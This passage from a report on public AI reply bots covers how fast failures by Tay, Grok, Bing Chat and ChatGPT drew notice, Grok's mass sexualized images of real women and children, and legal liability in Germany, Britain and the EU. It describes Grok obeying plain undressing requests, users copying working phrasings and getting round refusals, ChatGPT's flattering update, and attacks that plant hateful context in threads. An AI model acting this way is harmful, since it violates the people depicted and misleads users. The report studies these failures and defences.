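For Tay, the table assumes that Thomas's timeline uses Eastern time when it says a user found the "repeat after me" command at about 4:50 p.m. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Tay signed off shortly after midnight, and The Verge (2016) had a story up before 6:50 that morning. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from a Nigerian technology site, put Tay's first tweet at 1:14 p.m., which would be 8:14 a.m. Eastern if the site used Lagos time. Even if the table's assumption is wrong, the delay before Microsoft acted can't be much more than 16 hours.

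| Case | Start of the interval | Time to a major news report | Time to the operator's first known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 (public) | Discovery of the repeat command (Thomas) | 14 hours at most (The Verge) | About 7 hours (Quartz) |
| Grok, May 2025 (public) | Change to the prompt (Platformer) | About a day (Platformer) | Less than a day (Platformer) |
| Grok, July 2025 (public) | Faulty update (Engadget) | 2 days at most (NPR) | 16 hours (Engadget) |
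| Grok, November 2025 (public) | Update to Grok 4.1 (Engadget) | A few days at most (Engadget) | A few days at most (Engadget) |
| Grok, March 2026 (public) | Request about Liverpool (JOE) | 14 to 38 hours (Vurley) | 2 days at most (Sports Illustrated) |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 (private) | Roose's conversation (The New York Times) | 2 days (The New York Times) | 3 days (Microsoft) |
| Gemini, November 2024 (private) | Message to the student (CBS News) | A few days at most (CBS News) | Undated, but before Google's statement (CBS News) |
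| ChatGPT, April 2025 (private) | Flattering update (OpenAI) | 4 days at most (TechCrunch) | 2 days (OpenAI) |

The fairest comparison is between Grok in July 2025 and ChatGPT in April 2025, because both failures followed an update that reached many users at once. xAI shut its bot off after 16 hours. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions after about two days and began restoring the old version the next day. Public replies probably helped xAI, because its staff could see in one place how the bot was answering everyone. But Grok's praise for Hitler was alarming in a single reply, whereas ChatGPT's flattery could look like politeness until someone had seen a lot of it.

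Roose's case probably makes private chats seem to become scandals faster than they usually do. Roose is a journalist, and his newspaper published the transcript. Other Bing users had already been posting screenshots of hostile replies that week.

Operators sometimes act without prompting from the press. Tay was offline hours before the earliest report in the table, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's instructions before TechCrunch's article. In both cases the companies could see the problem themselves or hear about it from users.

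### The story that waited until December

On May 4, 2025, Grok posted an altered photo of a woman after a user asked it to remove her underwear, according to Dubawa (2025), a Nigerian fact-checking organization. Two days later, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) described how anyone could reply to a woman's photo with a similar request and get a picture of her in a bikini or lingerie. Grok refused to show people fully nude, but it often posted the altered image under the woman's post.

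A two-day delay is close to the delays for the public cases in the table, and the images were easy to find. Dubawa found one that had 121,700 views by May 24. When a woman reported a request to undress her, X emailed her that it didn't break the rules. Her followers also reported the account that made the request, and X suspended it for a few minutes.

According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for "nudifying" photos*, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that" after the May report, which may explain why the story faded. If so, the publicity led to an early fix and may have headed off a scandal. But the refusals can't have been very thorough, because Dubawa was still describing the requests as becoming a norm late that month.

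Where it happened may have mattered too. Newcombe noted that the practice seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot*, from the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital, cited a report that people in India were doing it as well. Officials and editors in Europe and the United States may have paid less attention to women in Kenya and India, but that is hard to prove, since American outlets did run the story.

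On December 24, Musk announced a feature that let users edit other people's images on X without their permission. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Dupré, 2026) dates the surge in undressing requests to December 28–31. On January 2, India's government demanded action and French prosecutors promised an investigation. By January 6, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) was describing a backlash from governments around the world. *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (404 Media, 2026) wrote that the images had taken over X "seemingly overnight", but traced the abuse on the platform back years.

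Grok's replies were just as public in May as in December, so their being public can't explain the delay of almost eight months. The new editing tool, the greater number of images and their more explicit content are better explanations. Public replies didn't make X act quickly either. Musk's first response, on January 2, was a laughing emoji. X limited image editing to paying users on January 9, 12 days after the surge began, and stopped @grok from putting real people in revealing clothing five days later, on January 14. It had acted far faster in July 2025.

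### Failures that leave no interval

The table includes only cases that made headlines. A bad reply that nobody reported has no date of news coverage, so it can't be in the table, however long it has gone unnoticed. This makes bad replies seem to become scandals faster than they do. If one bad reply in a thousand reached the news after a day and the other 999 never did, a table of scandals would show only the one-day delay.

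Missing cases could also distort the comparison between public and private bots. A private failure usually becomes known only if the user is upset or amused enough to publish it, and such users tend to publish soon. Slower cases, such as a user who mentions a disturbing chat a year later, may never reach the news. The delay between a private failure and the scandal could therefore look much shorter than it would if every failure were known.

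Journalists also decide much of what enters the record. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study of the technology behind AI-generated intimate images, drew heavily on news investigations because earlier research had found that harms come to light through journalism. In May 2025, 404 Media learned of the undressing requests from one researcher, Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat.

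Staff may know about a problem before any journalist does. New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok's images alleges that warnings from staff went unheeded, according to the AI news blog MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If so, X took longer to act than the public record shows.

A better study would start from bad replies and track what happened to them. Migliarini and colleagues already have 366 toxic Grok replies. A researcher could search for news stories and popular screenshots of each one and record how many replies surfaced and when. Doing the same for private chats would require a company's logs.

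### Correction and lost evidence

The image scandal is the best evidence that visibility speeds correction, because the same company ran a public and a private version of Grok. X announced its restriction on the @grok account on January 14, 2026. Dupré noted that Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported the next day that Grok's separate app and website were still producing realistic nude images of real people. X may have dealt with its own platform first because regulators had written to it about what was happening there.

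Outsiders could measure the public images, too. Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content, estimated how fast they were appearing on December 31, when the surge was only days old. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated the total from X's data. Indicator could report only that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images, had found people using the private app to make sexual images of children.

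Operators usually respond to a public failure by deleting the replies. Microsoft deleted many of Tay's tweets and blocked users who had prompted them, according to Quartz, but screenshots kept circulating. In May 2025, many of Grok's posts about South Africa disappeared within hours, and Platformer could report only that "someone" had deleted them.

There are good reasons to delete posts. People bereaved at Hillsborough shouldn't have to keep finding those posts so that researchers can study them. The law also sometimes requires removal. Ding and colleagues explain that since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown didn't consent to their posting.

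Still, once a public reply is deleted, it is hardly easier to check than a private chat. Outsiders have screenshots, and the company has any records it kept. A screenshot often lacks the request, the thread and the final number of views, which researchers need to tell whether a user dictated the reply and how many people saw it. Samples collected after a deletion also miss some of the worst replies.

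An operator could keep a record of the replies it deletes. It could publish the time of each removal, the type of request and the number of views, and let approved researchers read the text under supervision. The archive would have to exclude sexual images of children. xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025, which helps outsiders see what the bot was told, but they can't check what it posted if the replies have been deleted.

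## What happens when the provocation targets another person?

Around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok to turn photos of other people into sexualized images. Grok posted the results as public replies, so they often appeared under the victim's own post, and other users could see which wording had worked. Estimates range from 1.8 million images, counting only those of women, to 3 million. Some of the images showed children. In January, X restricted Grok's public account. Such images became much rarer there, but Grok's app and website continued to generate them in private.

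When users got Grok to rank Musk above LeBron James, they made Grok and its owner look foolish. The New Year requests used Grok against other people. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates platforms, points out in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that plain requests were enough and users didn't have to get around a safeguard.

### Under the victim's own post

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day, she found users asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed the bot would refuse, but it complied, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). When she protested on X, copycats asked for even more explicit pictures, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*, a version of the story in the Kenyan newspaper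 Nation. Yukari spoke of "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine".

A stranger only had to tag Grok under the photo for this to happen. With an ordinary "nudify" website, the user has to save a photo, upload it and then find a way to show the result to anyone. People also make such images for one another on forums. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan's board for adult requests, found that volunteers there answered 22.6% of requests. Anyone can read the board, but the person in the picture has little reason to look there.

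Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the data report behind AI Forensics' brief, measured where people were calling Grok. On January 2, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between December 25 and January 1, without filtering them by subject. Of these, 95.3% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of the replies the person tagging Grok wasn't the author of the original post. A language model that sorted the posts classed at least a quarter of them as requests for images. (The later brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images, which the data report doesn't support.)

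The 95% figure reflects how people normally use Grok and isn't in itself a sign of abuse. In autumn 2025, Mei and colleagues had already found that about 94% of tags came below an existing post. Once Grok could edit photos, this habit put the edited photos under other people's posts too.

Few people may have seen any one image if the image replies got no more than Grok's usual few dozen views. But an image can still do a lot of harm when those few people include the woman in the photo and some of her followers.

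Most targets were probably not famous. A Google Gemini model recognized a public figure in only 6% of the 20,000 Grok images that Bouchaud also collected, although it would have missed lesser-known celebrities. People who complained sometimes fared worse afterwards. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that users had made explicit images from her profile photos, some of which depicted her as a minor. She also said that X took away her paid verified status after she spoke out (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

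Since August 2025, Grok's own website had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, and people made far more explicit images there than anything @grok posted. Anyone who only wanted a picture could have made it there in private, so choosing the public bot suggests that at least some users wanted the victim, or an audience, to see the result. Convenience is also a good explanation, since tagging the bot took seconds and the photo was already in the thread. The pile-on after Yukari's protest is harder to explain by convenience, because those users were replying to a woman who had just objected.

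### Copying in the open

As with the Musk comparisons, users could build on requests they saw others make. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit. Users who appeared to be male then added sexual and degrading requests in the comments, several of them under one post, and Grok carried them out.

*Grok’d*, by the British nonprofit Centre for Information Resilience, analyzed the wording of about 1,640 requests that users posted in a single hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical, as if users had copied and pasted them. Women were the subject of 72% of the requests, and almost all of those were sexual. About two thirds of the requests about men were sexual, and others aimed to humiliate them or turn them into ethnic caricatures.

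The repeated wording is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so its sample was bound to share vocabulary. The requests were also simple commands, which people can phrase the same way independently. Some of the repetition could come from individuals reusing their own wording, since CIR found a group of prolific accounts, and the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from only 8,500 users. Neither team traced a phrase from one user to another. Clusters of requests under single posts are better evidence, because someone adding the fifth request has probably read some of the other four.

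Requests for Grok to undress people had been increasing throughout December, according to AI Forensics, and a post by Musk probably sped up the trend. On December 31 he shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, date the surge in interest to that day. In the nine days starting then, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

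When users copy each other's methods in public, anyone who wants to stop them can see those methods too. On January 9, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users were using to make sexual images of children. X's staff could have found them just as fast, and repeated phrases are among the easier things for a company to block.

### How many images?

Four teams measured Grok's output during the surge.

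| Team | Period | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images, with no filter for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues, The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 of 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualized images of men, women or children (65%) |
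| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by @grok | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour (85%) |

The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes mostly from whom the teams counted. The New York Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children. Just under 2 million of the Center's 3 million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so the two counts of women nearly agree. Four fifths of the people AI Forensics found in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire. The comparable share was 41% for the newspaper and at most 43% for the Center. The periods and definitions aren't identical, but the agreement is reassuring because the three teams used different samples and software.

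The two extra days in the Center's period explain very little, because they added only about 200,000 images to the total.

Estimates of sexualized images depend on the definition used. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and situations, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That would include a picture a man requested of himself in swimming trunks as a joke. The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people review a selection. It called its figure conservative.

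The Center's software classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. For a random sample that large, the margin of error on the resulting 65% is less than one percentage point either way. Errors by the software are a bigger concern. The Center used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored 95% on a measure combining the share of flagged images that were truly sexualized and the share of sexualized images it caught, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026).

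The estimate for children is much less certain. Staff checked 101 images by hand, and the Center scaled that count up to about 23,000. Chance alone could move that number by a fifth in either direction. A manual check of the slightly earlier AI Forensics sample, which was the same size, found less than a third as many: 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire who looked 18 or younger. Writers have since made the estimate sound firmer than it is. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center took steps to avoid viewing abuse material in the legal sense, and its estimate was of sexualized images of children, a category that includes swimwear. Even the lower figures mean that a company's official account posted thousands of such images.

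Oh's 85% is well above the other shares. If 6,700 images an hour made up 85% of the output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in all. The New York Times total averages about 20,000 an hour. Perhaps Oh sampled a quiet day, or collected only part of the output, in which sexual images were overrepresented. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported Oh's analysis and used it to compare X with the five other leading sites for such images, which averaged 79 new ones an hour. That comparison holds up even if Oh's figure for Grok is off by a large factor, but it covers only images that outsiders could find.

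Outsiders caught far fewer of the requests. Reuters counted 102 public attempts in ten minutes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a DW report. That pace equals about 600 an hour, and CIR found 1,640 in an hour, both far below 20,000 images. Both searches evidently missed most of the activity, which is another reason to be careful with CIR's finding about repeated wording.

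### What the counts couldn't check

The Center looked at finished images without the prompts or original photos, so it couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented a person, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the person shown had agreed. Some users surely asked for pictures of themselves. The New York Times also classified the images, so its figure of 1.8 million is likewise a count of sexualized images rather than victims, and the same woman might appear in many of them.

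Bouchaud's data offer some evidence against large-scale consent, since 97.5% of the tags of Grok came from someone other than the original author. But that figure covers every kind of request, including the questions that made up much of the sample, and nobody has published a figure for image requests alone. The person who posts a photo also isn't always the person in it. For example, a fan might post a picture of an actress, and another fan might ask Grok to alter it.

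The requesters' gender is also uncertain. Bouchaud found that about 83% of the people requesting images appeared male, judging by either profile photo or first name. But fewer than a third of the accounts had a photo with a face or a recognizable first name, so the 83% figure doesn't cover the rest.

None of these teams measured how many people saw the images. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on January 6 that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, which may have contributed, but nobody outside X can say by how much.

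After complaints, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still up on X on January 15. Even where X had removed the post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.

### Restricting only the public account

X responded by restricting the public bot but, for a while, not the private one, which created a natural comparison between them. The restrictions came in two steps that are easy to confuse.

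Late on Thursday, January 8, US time (January 9 in Europe), X limited image requests to @grok to paying subscribers. This reduced how many users could ask Grok to undress people, but Grok still did it for those who could. According to AI Forensics, verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept the same pace and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by about four fifths. St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Users could also still open the menu on an image, have Grok edit it for free and post the result, according to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*.

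After the second step, the January 14 ban on showing real people in revealing clothing, Grok "largely ignored" such requests, according to Conger and colleagues, but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. AI Forensics found that the share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half at New Year to below 10% on January 13 and 14. Most of those two days came before the announcement, so X may have already been quietly tightening its filters, or the paywall and fading interest may have contributed to the drop. The total number of images had also shrunk, so the number showing people in minimal attire must have fallen by more than the percentages suggest.

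Grok behaved very differently in private chat. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test in which nine Reuters journalists in the US and Britain gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, including 17 in which the journalists had told it that the picture would be used to degrade the person. In a second round at the end of the month, it complied with 29 of 43. The drop from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly the same requests, so the problem lay with Grok's safeguards and not with private chat itself.

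AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok outside the public feed and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics doesn't explain in its brief how it selected the conversations, so they may not be typical.

This is far from a clean experiment, because no one ran the Reuters test on the private chatbot before January 14 or on the public account afterwards. It also doesn't show whether people who lost the public bot moved to the app. The restriction did clearly remove the features that came from the bot being public. Far fewer women found an altered photo of themselves in their notifications, and users saw far fewer successful requests they could copy.

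A user could still make an image privately and post it to X, although it would then appear under the user's own name. The user could also send it to the victim's colleagues. One journalist in the test described that plan to Grok, which made the picture anyway. A woman whose picture circulates that way may not find out for months, if ever. She is spared the public humiliation while she doesn't know, but she also can't report the image or ask anyone to take it down, and no researcher will count it.

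Later in 2026, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok's website, and links to such material on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the images were removed from the website and that X took down the links soon afterwards. By then, X had repeated its promise that users could not use its tools to undress real people.

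## Does posting in public change who is held responsible?

Posting in public does change who is held responsible, mainly by giving the operator duties it wouldn't otherwise have. A court in Hamburg treated a false Grok reply on X as xAI's own statement. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can investigate X over illegal images that Grok posted publicly, but not xAI over similar images made in its separate app. German courts have also held companies liable for AI answers on their own websites, so operators can be responsible for output that never appeared in a feed. Neither of the two big regulatory cases over Grok on X has produced a decision. The European Commission's was still pending in early December 2026, and Ofcom's was open at its last update in October.

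### The Campact case

On August 6, 2025, Grok replied to a German-speaking user on X with a list of organizations described as relying heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the remark that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

On September 23, the Hamburg regional court granted Campact an injunction (LG Hamburg, 2025) that forbids xAI to repeat the claim, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court saw no reason to think X users discount Grok's posts because a machine wrote them. Grok presents its answers as based on facts, so the court expected users to give them extra weight. It held xAI responsible for the posts as operator of the @grok account, and found that xAI had in any case made the claim its own by presenting it there.

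That reasoning makes it hard for an operator to blame the software. Because xAI had published the claim, the court could apply the ordinary standards of German press law, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. Those standards required xAI to show that the claim was true, and it submitted nothing. The order doesn't mention how many people had seen the reply, and Campact's case didn't depend on anyone having reposted it.

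The ruling is a weak precedent, though. It is an interim order, made without a hearing, in a dispute the court valued at €10,000. It also doesn't discuss what the user had asked, so it doesn't settle whether an operator is liable when someone provokes a false claim on purpose. *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes a Hamburg ruling that operators are liable for publicly accessible false statements. The entry is AI-written and may be a late report of the same injunction.

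xAI might still have been held responsible if Grok had made the claim in a private chat. In defamation law, a statement generally counts as published once one person other than its subject has read it. Two German rulings from May 2026 also held companies responsible for AI answers outside any social feed. A Munich court found Google liable for AI summaries above its search results that linked a publishing house to dubious business practices (TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*). In a case about false statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website, the appeal court in Hamm held that the company running the chatbot, rather than the supplier of the technology, can be responsible (Ground News, 2026). That judgment isn't final because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*,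 2026).

So a German operator may be liable for an answer that only one person read. Publication makes the false claim much easier to discover and prove. Campact could point the judges to a post that was still online.

### Did the users do it?

Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack on Tay, while Musk has mostly held users responsible for what Grok produces. On January 14, 2026, with Grok's sexualized images in the news, he wrote in a post reproduced by HODL FM that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images, it does so only according to user requests".

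Grok gave a similar defense of its football posts in March. Elliott reported that it also told users the Hillsborough post wasn't hate speech under British law, because football fans aren't a protected group. These replies don't show what xAI's lawyers think, but under the Hamburg court's reasoning, xAI published them too.

The American magazine Reason made the fullest version of the argument that users are responsible for what they prompt Grok to post. Its article *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* called Grok "merely a tool" that can't post anything unless a user prompts it. The article said that holding X or Musk responsible for those prompts was "nonsensical" and that penalties would amount to censorship.

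Every reply starts with a request, but some requests contribute much more than others. Reason quotes a user who asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota". Jota, a footballer, and his brother had died in the same car crash, and Grok accused Jota of murdering him. Here the user supplied the lie, much as Tay's users did. In the Hillsborough request, the user asked for abuse, and Grok added the false accusation against the fans. The person who asked "Who is this lady?" in July 2025 asked for nothing offensive. The tool argument fits the Jota post best, but even there the user couldn't have made the accusation appear under Grok's name without Grok's help. A newspaper is responsible for the letters it prints, even though readers write them. xAI might object that an editor picks the letters, while nobody at the company picks Grok's replies, but xAI decided to post them without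 an editor.

Reason's worry about censorship is harder to dismiss. Grok may have been right that its Hillsborough post was legal, and English defamation law doesn't protect the dead, so Jota's family would struggle to sue. The British government responded to the football posts by saying that chatbots which let users share content "must prevent illegal content including hatred and abusive material". But a post can be abusive without being illegal, and a government that presses a platform to remove lawful insults is doing roughly what Reason fears. So far the pressure over the football posts seems to have ended with that statement. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists Ofcom's steps on X and Grok up to October, and none concern those posts.

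German law leaves some room to blame a user. In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court held the operators of a language model liable for its output because they control the act. The court accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not when the prompts are simple, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. The case is under appeal, and no court has applied this test to a public reply bot. If one did, "do a vulgar post" and a request to put a woman in a bikini would surely count as simple prompts.

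The user xAI sued is a far better candidate for blame. In July 2026, the company sued Terry Harwood of South Carolina in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexual images of children and adults from ordinary photos. Police had arrested Harwood in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, the complaint alleges that he opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his prompts after Grok refused them. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes the complaint's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". xAI wants damages and a permanent ban. It also says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests (Brittain (2026), in *Musk's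 xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*).

If those allegations are true, Harwood worked hard to defeat the safeguards. The New Year images on X were different, because plain requests were enough and @grok posted the results itself. A judgment against Harwood also wouldn't clear xAI, because a court can hold both the user and the company responsible.

### What Ofcom can and can't investigate

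In Britain, the legal position depends mostly on whether a service lets users share content. The Online Safety Act regulates search services, pornography and services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the bot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the duties on illegal content apply only to answers that users share with one another or encounter through search.

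X's duties under the Act therefore cover an illegal picture that Grok posts under a woman's photo, but not the same picture if a user makes it in the separate Grok app and keeps it. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, and was considering only whether xAI complied with the age-check rules for pornography.

German and British law hold operators responsible in different ways. The Hamburg court treated Grok's reply as xAI's own statement, so one false reply was enough for an injunction. Britain's Online Safety Act treats Grok's images as content that users encounter on X. X has to assess and reduce the risk and take illegal posts down quickly, but a single bad reply doesn't prove that it failed to do so.

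Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts. Ofcom found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography behind X's age gates, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the child-safety duties without clearing X of breaching them (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had not yet issued a provisional finding and promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

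Other British rules apply whether or not anyone posts the result. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Previously, the offense was sharing such an image or threatening to. The new law applies equally to a user who types the request into a private app and one who tags @grok. The country's data protection regulator is also investigating X and xAI over how Grok used people's personal data.

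The gap for private chatbots may close. The government has said it will seek powers to bring them clearly within the Act, according to a Financial Times report quoted by CREATe, a copyright and technology law research center. Until then, the law gives companies a reason to fix the public bot first, as X did in January. X's restrictions reportedly didn't apply even to the Grok assistant on the same platform, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm.

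### The European Commission's case

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, including for the spread of manipulated sexual images. It is also checking whether X submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

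Who is responsible depends largely on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle, who studied their legal and technical links, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed its risks. X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok as a risk, and one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The Commission has already fined X €120 million, but for other breaches, including paid blue checkmarks that it considered deceptive. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court and that the US Justice Department asked in September to support the challenge.

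These platform duties don't strictly require a public feed. The Commission has since counted ChatGPT among the services large enough to fall under the Act's extra rules (Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*).

### Blocks and lawsuits

In July 2025, a court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked access to some of Grok's replies after prosecutors said they insulted President Erdoğan and religious values. A court can block individual replies only when they have public web addresses.

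The blocks of January 2026 were much broader, since blocking a whole service also stops its private chats. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access to Grok over the sexual images it generated, and all three had lifted their blocks by early February.

Most of the people suing xAI object to more than publication. Ashley St. Clair sued in New York in January over the altered photos of her on X. She complains both that Grok made the images and that xAI didn't take them down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The failure to take them down matters only because other people could see them. Her lawyer also calls Grok "a not reasonably safe product", a claim that would apply equally to a private app. Robert King Law Firm, which represents claimants in such cases, says that xAI countersued on the grounds that St. Clair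 should have filed her suit in Texas.

In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato is seeking damages over sexual deepfakes and an order for xAI to comply with the rules, according to Çıtak's *UK lawmaker sues xAI over explicit Grok-generated deepfakes*. Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law. Plaintiffs in a US class action, which others joined in July, allege that image models were used to make sexual images of children (Michigan Public, 2026). Paris prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation, and Musk has declined to cooperate. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

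### Which duties depend on publication

Some of the newest European rules regulate the AI system itself. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are AI, and deepfakes have had to be labeled (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). A ban on "nudification" tools followed on December 2. It covers systems built to make sexual images of people without their consent and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026)).

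| Duty | Does it apply to a private assistant? | What a public reply adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not making false, damaging claims about people (Germany) | Probably, after the rulings on Google and the medical practice | Proof that anyone can open, and more readers |
| Keeping illegal content from other users (UK) | Only for answers that users share or that come through search | The duty itself, in most cases |
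| Removing illegal posts quickly (UK) | Rarely, because there is usually no post | The duty itself |
| Assessing risks across the service (EU) | Only for the largest services, now including ChatGPT | The risk that the platform spreads the reply |
| Age checks for pornography (UK) | Yes | Little |
| Handling personal data lawfully (UK) | Yes | Possibly a further use of the data to justify |
| Preventing nonconsensual sexual images (EU) | Yes | Nothing |
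| Saying that it is AI, and labeling deepfakes (EU) | Yes | Nothing |

If a user gets a private assistant to defame somebody and posts a screenshot of the answer, the user has made it public, and the platform hosting the screenshot has a duty to deal with it if it is illegal. The assistant's maker may still be held responsible for generating it. When @grok replies in public, Musk's group owns the company that generated the reply, the account that posted it and the platform that displayed it, so xAI and X have no independent publisher to blame.

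## What must developers defend against, and which defences have worked?

A public reply bot faces the same threats as a private assistant, plus at least five that come from answering in a feed. Two blunt defenses have the best record on X. Switching the bot off stopped the antisemitic replies of July 2025, and barring @grok from putting real people in revealing clothing made such images much rarer on the public account. The subtler defenses mostly failed or left too little evidence to judge.

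### What the feed adds

Strangers write part of a public bot's input, so a hateful thread can shape the answer to a harmless question. Training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't help much when the request contains nothing bad. For example, the user who asked Grok which historical figure could best deal with "this problem" relied on the posts above for the hateful content. Migliarini and colleagues argue that the threat model (the set of attacks a developer plans for) is different for public feeds than for private chat.

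Users can also provoke misbehavior by requesting a particular style, because Grok tends to put the style ahead of its moderation rules. Someone who asks a private assistant for a vulgar rant knows it is a performance, but on X other people see the obscenities under the company's name, perhaps in a screenshot that omits the request.

A public bot can also hurt people who never talked to it. A stranger can ask it to alter a woman's photo, and the result appears under her post. CIR found that some users then blamed women for having posted ordinary photos. A nudity filter can prevent only some of this harm. AI Forensics points out that editing a photo to remove a Muslim woman's hijab also violates her, even if the result isn't sexually explicit.

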